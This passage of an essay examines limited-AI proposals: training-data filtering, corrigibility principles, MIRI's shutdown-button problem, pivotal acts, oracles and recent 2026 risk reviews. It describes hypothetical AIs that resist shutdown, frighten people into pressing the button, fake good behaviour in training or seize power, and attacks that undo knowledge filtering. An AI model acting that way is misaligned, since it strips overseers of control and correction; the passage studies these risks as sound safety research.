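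The reserved part also absorbed material that nobody had labelled. In a separate experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model, most of what the network learned from unlabelled Spanish text ended up in the Spanish part. The method made training about 5 or 6% less efficient. The biology model had only 254 million parameters, so the result is a proof of concept. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the same principle to mixture-of-experts models, which are already divided into sub-networks called experts. Hazardous text trains only certain experts, which developers can then remove.

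These methods work best on facts that a model can't deduce. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training signal for individual skills and found that progress on everything else made up for much of the missing signal. One chess model got no explicit training in getting out of check, yet it ranked the legal replies nearly as well as a model with that training. When the researchers supplied the missing data, models learned the skill from a small fraction of the data a new model would need, and the fraction shrank as the models improved. They learned an unrelated rule of equal difficulty, used as a control, much more slowly, which suggests that the head start came from what they already knew. A language model with 7 billion parameters regained a withheld programming language in the same way.

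This comes close to directly demonstrating Yudkowsky's point that a general system can derive particular abilities. It also fits the medical results better than it first appears to. Rathi and Radford found that filtering left larger models further behind, but that they also needed less retraining to catch up, as a share of the computing power used in their original training. Developers can make this retraining harder. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pushed a model away from medical knowledge during training as well as filtering it out, and at 1 billion parameters an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. But the abilities that people most fear in an AGI, such as planning and persuasion, are probably more like the chess skill than like a list of facts about viruses.

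Drive looks even harder to remove. Other researchers have filtered toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

These experiments also don't test whether an AI would try to recover the missing knowledge itself. In all of them, a person decides to restore it, collects the texts and runs the training. An AI that needed biology for its job could read about it. O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple version of this with 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models answered well. Adding another safeguard prevented this, but no defense withstood an attack that combined further training with such passages.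 Filtering controls what an AI knows when it starts work, but Arbital's kind of limit also requires that the AI never look for the rest.

### An AI that agrees with its limits

An AI that shared its makers' reasons for limiting its thinking would have no reason to look for ways around the limit. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that sees itself as its programmers do, as unfinished and possibly mistaken. When its calculations strongly favor a drastic action, it takes this as a reason to ask them first. Ordinary uncertainty about its goals would not produce this attitude. If the AI believes that the right goal depends on what is in the programmers' heads, the direct way to resolve its uncertainty is to take their brains apart, learn everything in them and carry on without the programmers.

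The hope is that corrigibility has a core much simpler than human values, which would be the same for aliens building an AI or for an AI building another AI. An AI might learn this core by asking how it would want a faulty helper of its own to behave, and then accept the limits it would put on that helper. Arbital's page recommends many specific safeguards, with the AI's general corrigibility as a second line of defense, because nobody could test that corrigibility well enough to know that it would still work in a much smarter AI.

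Yudkowsky later wrote out such a set of safeguards. In *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) he announced a list of principles for a "Bounded Thing", an AI meant to do one task or kind of task without destroying the world. The list formed part of a work of fiction set in an imaginary civilization called dath ilan, and a reader reposted it as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. It has sixteen principles, and several are limits on thought:

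- Behaviorism: the Thing does not model other minds in accurate detail.
- Domaining: it learns only what its task requires and mostly searches within one subject at a time. It should not be reasoning about its operators while it designs a molecular tool.
- Whitelisting: its makers define every boundary by what is inside, so anything they forgot stays outside.
- Myopia: where possible, separate copies do each stage of a job, and none looks beyond the end of its own stage.
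- Bounded probabilities: it does not plan around extremely unlikely events, below 0.0001% for example. If it can't find an adequate plan without them, it raises an alarm.

The list also includes taskishness, mild optimization and low impact. Other principles keep people involved. The Thing thinks in concepts that its operators can follow, leaves vital steps to them when they can do them, and builds off-switches into both itself and its plans. It prefers an ordinary banana to a genetically engineered one if either would solve the problem. A separate component checks plans for long-range effects and may think further ahead than the planner, but it can only raise a warning. The last principle is the deep, general understanding of corrigibility, which the fictional experts advise against attempting in a hurry.

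MIRI has become more pessimistic about getting any of this into a real AI. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces its 2025 explanation, which MIRI published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because solving hard problems means finding unexpected plans and getting around obstacles, and its makers' restrictions are also obstacles to an AI working on a problem. A more capable AI is better at the kind of thinking that gets past them.

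MIRI's example is again a shutdown button. Let U₁ score how well the AI follows instructions and U₂ how cleanly it shuts down. The makers want the AI to pursue U₁ until somebody presses the button and U₂ afterwards. If they simply write code that swaps the scores, an AI pursuing U₁ will expect a worse result after the swap, so it will protect the button from being pressed or delete the code. They could instead give it a single score from the beginning:

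V = U₁ if nobody has pressed the button, and V = U₂ if somebody has.

Now the AI has no reason to delete the code, but it still compares the score it expects from continuing to work with the score it expects from shutting down. If it expects 0.5 from working and 0.8 from shutting down, it gains 0.3 by frightening someone into pressing the button. If it expects more from working, it gains by keeping people away from the button. The makers could rescale the scores so that both options are worth 0.8, but the first setback at work would lower the expected score for working, and the AI would again gain by getting the button pressed. MIRI ran workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, and nobody found a really good answer.

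A few unsuccessful workshops are weak evidence that no answer exists, and MIRI acknowledges that the field has put far less effort into this problem than physicists have put into string theory. The example also assumes an AI that weighs every consequence of the button, which a limited AI is not supposed to do. MIRI doubts most strongly that today's companies could make an AI that stays corrigible as it grows into a superintelligence. A limited AI would not have to stay corrigible through such growth if its makers can keep it from growing.

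## Whether a limited AI could do enough to matter

A limit that keeps an AI harmless can also keep it from doing anything important. A perfectly safe AI is easy to build if it doesn't have to be useful, and Arbital's *Pivotal act* gives the example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. According to the page, the central question for limited-AI proposals is which pivotal act an AI could perform under restrictions that make it much safer to build.

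A pivotal act is an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, the term means something that secures a good outcome for humanity or makes one much more likely. The page suggests examples such as making people far more intelligent than anyone now alive, or preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, even for a while. Curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market don't qualify, because neither would change the danger from AI.

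The definition is strict to exclude strained arguments. For example, a researcher who wants a grant for AI safety might study how self-driving trucks cause unemployment. Unemployment could slow economic growth, slower growth could make countries more hostile to each other, and hostility could make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step is possible, but trucking is only one small influence among many.

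An AI that cured cancer would matter to patients, but Arbital's higher standard is a pivotal act. That standard makes sense only if somebody is likely to build a catastrophic AI unless something decisive happens first. A reader who doubts this has much less reason to require a pivotal act, and could judge a limited AI by how useful it is in ordinary terms.

### A safe oracle and a useful genie

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* describes an extreme version, the provability oracle, which sits in a shielded box and writes proofs of theorems that people have chosen. A simple program, whose exact code the oracle doesn't know, checks each proof. The program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, then deletes the proof. Nobody reads the proof, so the oracle can't use it to pass on a manipulative message or a dangerous design. Unless the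 checker has a flaw, the only output is a trustworthy answer about one theorem.

Nobody has described a way to save the world by learning which theorems are provable. Someone could build the oracle and hope that another person thinks of the right theorem, but Arbital's *Relevant powerful agent* calls this a "hail Mary step", after the desperate long pass in American football.

The contrasting example uses a behaviorist genie that can build molecular machines but hardly models minds. Its operators ask for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The genie has to design the device without testing it on simulations of whole human brains. The operators then copy the minds of fifty researchers into computers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, which gives each researcher a century of thinking time in less than four days.

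The researchers might still fail to work out how to align an AI. Arbital counts the upload as pivotal anyway, because the fifty researchers would no longer be racing the rest of the world and would have practically unlimited time to check their work. The genie would also produce the only uploads in existence, whereas the provability oracle would add to a large pool of mathematical progress.

The example sets the genie a hard task, because the order concerns human brains and the genie's makers have tried to keep it from thinking about human minds. One open problem Arbital lists is how to ask for a simulation accurate enough that the uploaded person isn't psychotic. Brain scanning is also dangerous. *Pivotal act* lists among its possible catastrophes a very detailed brain scan that reveals how the brain's algorithms work and quickly leads to an unaligned AI based on them. The operators would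 presumably need scans of about that quality.

*Relevant limited AI* asks for a task that would make great progress on the larger problem and would suit a limited AI in one of three ways:

- The finished result is exceptionally easy to specify. This helps only if researchers already have a reliable way to keep the AI's impact low while it gets there.
- An AI that runs on known algorithms and does not improve itself can do the task. Its makers then avoid the problem of keeping its goals stable while it rewrites itself.
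- The AI has so few options that people can contain it, but one of those options is a solution that they could not have found themselves.

The provability oracle shows that the last route is possible in mathematics, even though it sounds contradictory. People know exactly what counts as a proof but still cannot find most proofs. A similar arrangement is missing for a problem whose solution would make the world safe, and the page goes no further. Its final section was meant to cover what goes wrong when somebody eagerly says "We just need AI that does X!", but it contains only a note to fill it in later.

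### Why harmless AIs do not stop dangerous ones

Arbital rejects the idea of building only provability oracles, even if they are safe. It argues that humanity lacks the coordination to develop only one kind of AI indefinitely, and that an oracle offers no obvious way to stop anyone from building another kind.

*Pivotal act* compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary AIs, such as chess programs and voice assistants. Red aces are good superintelligences, and black aces are catastrophic ones. The dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops it. Companies may well sell voice assistants before anyone builds a general AI, but a good or catastrophic superintelligence could still come later.

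A joker that permanently prevented aces would be hugely significant, though not necessarily good. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, and this is what the uploaded researchers are supposed to achieve. A card that raised the chance of a red ace only from 50% to 51% would be well worth having, but not pivotal.

The metaphor shows why a safe product is not a plan for making the world safe, but it is less convincing about small improvements. Forty cards that each added one percentage point would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. If nobody can find one card that does as much, the small ones are the best available. Arbital warns that once people can claim credit for small and indirect effects, they will choose comfortable research that changes almost nothing. That is a good reason to be suspicious of such claims, but real small improvements could still add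 up.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

Arbital cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of an event that is not pivotal. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge announced such a proof on 20 November 2026. He had discovered it working with Anthropic's model Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

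The next day the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

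So far the event fits Arbital's classification. The problem was one of the hardest in mathematics, but solving it did not give anyone a way to align a superintelligence or to stop others from building one. The event also shows that part of the oracle design works in practice, since people can be sure of a theorem without trusting whatever produced the proof. But nobody deleted the proof after checking it, and the Lean community looks forward to mathematicians explaining the proof's new ideas. Mathematicians have to read the proof to do that, which gives them far more than a single yes or no and so removes the oracle's main protection.

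Claude is a general model and nobody confined it to theorems, so the proof is not evidence that a limited AI would have been enough. It also doesn't show whether a limited AI could perform any pivotal act. An event that is not pivotal, an ordinary card in Arbital's metaphor, can still be important as a warning that the aces are close. Williams asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

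### Whether a constrained AI could do the hard research

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated this with Yudkowsky in September 2021. Ngo thought developers could train an AI to prove theorems far better than people do without giving it goals about the outside world. He hoped something similar would work for science. An AI that had trained only on tasks lasting hours or days might analyze experiments brilliantly but lose track of what it was doing over a month. If it only answered questions, training would have done little to develop many of the traits it would need to take over the world. People could use such AIs to help solve alignment before anyone built a more dangerous kind.

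Yudkowsky agreed that theorem-proving might be fairly safe. He said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would switch to that research at once. He thought science was more dangerous because the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, and people have to judge results that no program can check. Alignment research seemed even more dangerous because it would involve writing AI code and modeling human psychology in great detail. He considered both more dangerous than designing molecular machines. This helps explain the appeal of the uploading example, in which the genie handles the machinery and people do the alignment research.

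He also doubted that training an AI only on limited tasks would keep its abilities limited. An AI trained to drive only red cars can drive blue ones too. As he remembered it, a language model called Transformer-XL had trained with a window of about 380 tokens and then worked with about 4,000. An AI trained only on short tasks might likewise manage longer ones.

Yudkowsky went further in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, where he wrote that "there are no pivotal weak acts". He argued that people can't prevent dangerous AI with the abilities they already have, so they need an AI that can do things they were not close to working out themselves. Such an AI would not be weak enough to be safe by default. His usual example of the power needed is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this plan and calls it a mild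 overestimate of what a pivotal act would take.

The makers of a limited AGI would therefore have to run a system that could kill everybody and rely on its design to stop it from doing so. Limits could still remove the dangers that the pivotal act does not require. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

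He assumes too quickly that if people can't do something, they can't work out how to do it. Sometimes people understand how to do a job but lack the time or the workers. A million copies of an AI no cleverer than a good researcher might finish such a job while people check the pieces. A million cooperating copies could be dangerous too, so this doesn't prove that a weak pivotal act exists, but his argument doesn't rule one out.

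Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, defends a similar hope in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that developers need AIs of intermediate ability that follow instructions safely, rather than an AI with values so good that they would let it run the universe. Most importantly, the AI must reject options like resisting shutdown or seizing power, though its reasons can be strange. He compares such an AI to an image classifier that makes some mistakes no person would make but is reliable enough to use. He thinks AIs powerful enough to transform research could plausibly do a great deal of useful work, including on alignment, if they follow instructions about as reliably as today's models do.

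Carlsmith acknowledges serious risks, including that an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't rule out, or might fake good behavior during training. He says that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous", and he wants people to quickly reach a point where they don't depend on this. His proposal also differs from a limited AGI in that his AI may notice a chance to seize power and refuse it, while an AI with Arbital's kind of limit would never look for one.

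Much of the disagreement is about timing. Ngo and Carlsmith hope that AIs will become good enough to help with alignment before they become able to defeat their operators. Yudkowsky thinks that AIs able to make a real difference to alignment are already dangerous. In 2021 he also expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world if somebody gave it more computing power.

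### Who gives the orders

A limited AI could also fail to matter because it is too slow. Paul Christiano made this point in a discussion with Yudkowsky on Arbital, as part of his case for an AI that predicts its orders and seldom asks for them. He pointed out that the people who make a genie's decisions will need advice from other AIs, which will also need people to make decisions. He thought the human effort required could grow exponentially and put the genie at an incredible disadvantage.

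Yudkowsky replied with an example in which a person can see inside ten barrels but an AI can't. The first nine barrels contain red balls, so the AI predicts that the tenth does too, but its balls are white. The prediction is reasonable given the evidence, but obviously wrong to the person looking into the barrel. People's judgements about new situations could surprise an AI in the same way, so he wanted to keep asking real people.

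He was also concerned about small errors adding up. Suppose a person would give an important warning in at least one of every 100 rounds of orders. In any single round, the best prediction is that they won't give it, so an AI that always makes the best prediction could go through all 100 rounds without taking the warning into account.

Yudkowsky largely accepted that a genie that predicted people accurately enough could act without most of their orders. But he did not expect the genies worth building to predict people that well, and a behaviorist genie would be bad at predicting them by design. Christiano's point about speed is strongest against a genie that has to compete with faster AIs for decades. It is much weaker if the genie's operators need only one pivotal act, because they could spend months checking it.

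A single decisive act, or pivotal act, gives enormous power to whoever orders it, so the moral hazard of a Task AGI is greatest when the AI can stop every rival project. Corrigibility doesn't protect against bad operators, because a corrigible AI lets them change its instructions. Limiting the AI's abilities offers some protection, since operators can't misuse an ability the AI lacks, but the pivotal act itself may require abilities that they could use for other purposes.

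Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. If a company intends to use its AGI to shut down everyone else's projects, its rivals have reason to fear it and race against it, and its own staff may find it hard to trust the company. Critch also argued that if the world needs a decisive change, one developer doesn't have to act alone, because governments and other institutions could make the change together.

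Yudkowsky has little confidence in cooperation. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so if the most powerful developers hold back, they only delay the danger unless progress in hardware and software stops worldwide. He also admits that every pivotal act he knows of is outside the range of mainstream political debate. This makes Critch's warning more serious, because a company with such a plan would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

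### Limits in 2026

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories from data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain the answers are. It would be much more useful than the provability oracle because people could ask it about nearly anything and read the answers, but they would lose the protection of a one-bit reply.

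Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI for scientific research, including research on AI safety, and as a guardrail for AIs that do act. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely a proposed action was to cause harm, and the system would block actions above a chosen level of risk. Yudkowsky's doubts about doing science safely apply to the research use. The guardrail could make other companies' AIs safer, but only if those companies install it, so it would probably need laws or agreements requiring its use to count as pivotal.

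Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, governs a model's priorities more than its abilities. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules. That last requirement addresses the nearest unblocked strategy problem, but it means models will fail some tasks that a model without it would finish. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody can yet tell how well its models will comply.

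Current models may be safe partly because they are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's own models to be low. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

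This gives some support to the idea that weakness can keep an AI safe when nobody is sure of its aims. But the models' weakness reflects what Anthropic had managed to build by July, not a safety measure it chose, and the company is trying to build more capable models. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation of its argument that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The makers of a limited AGI would have to keep its capabilities below a level they had chosen, even after they learned how to build something stronger and while their competitors built it.
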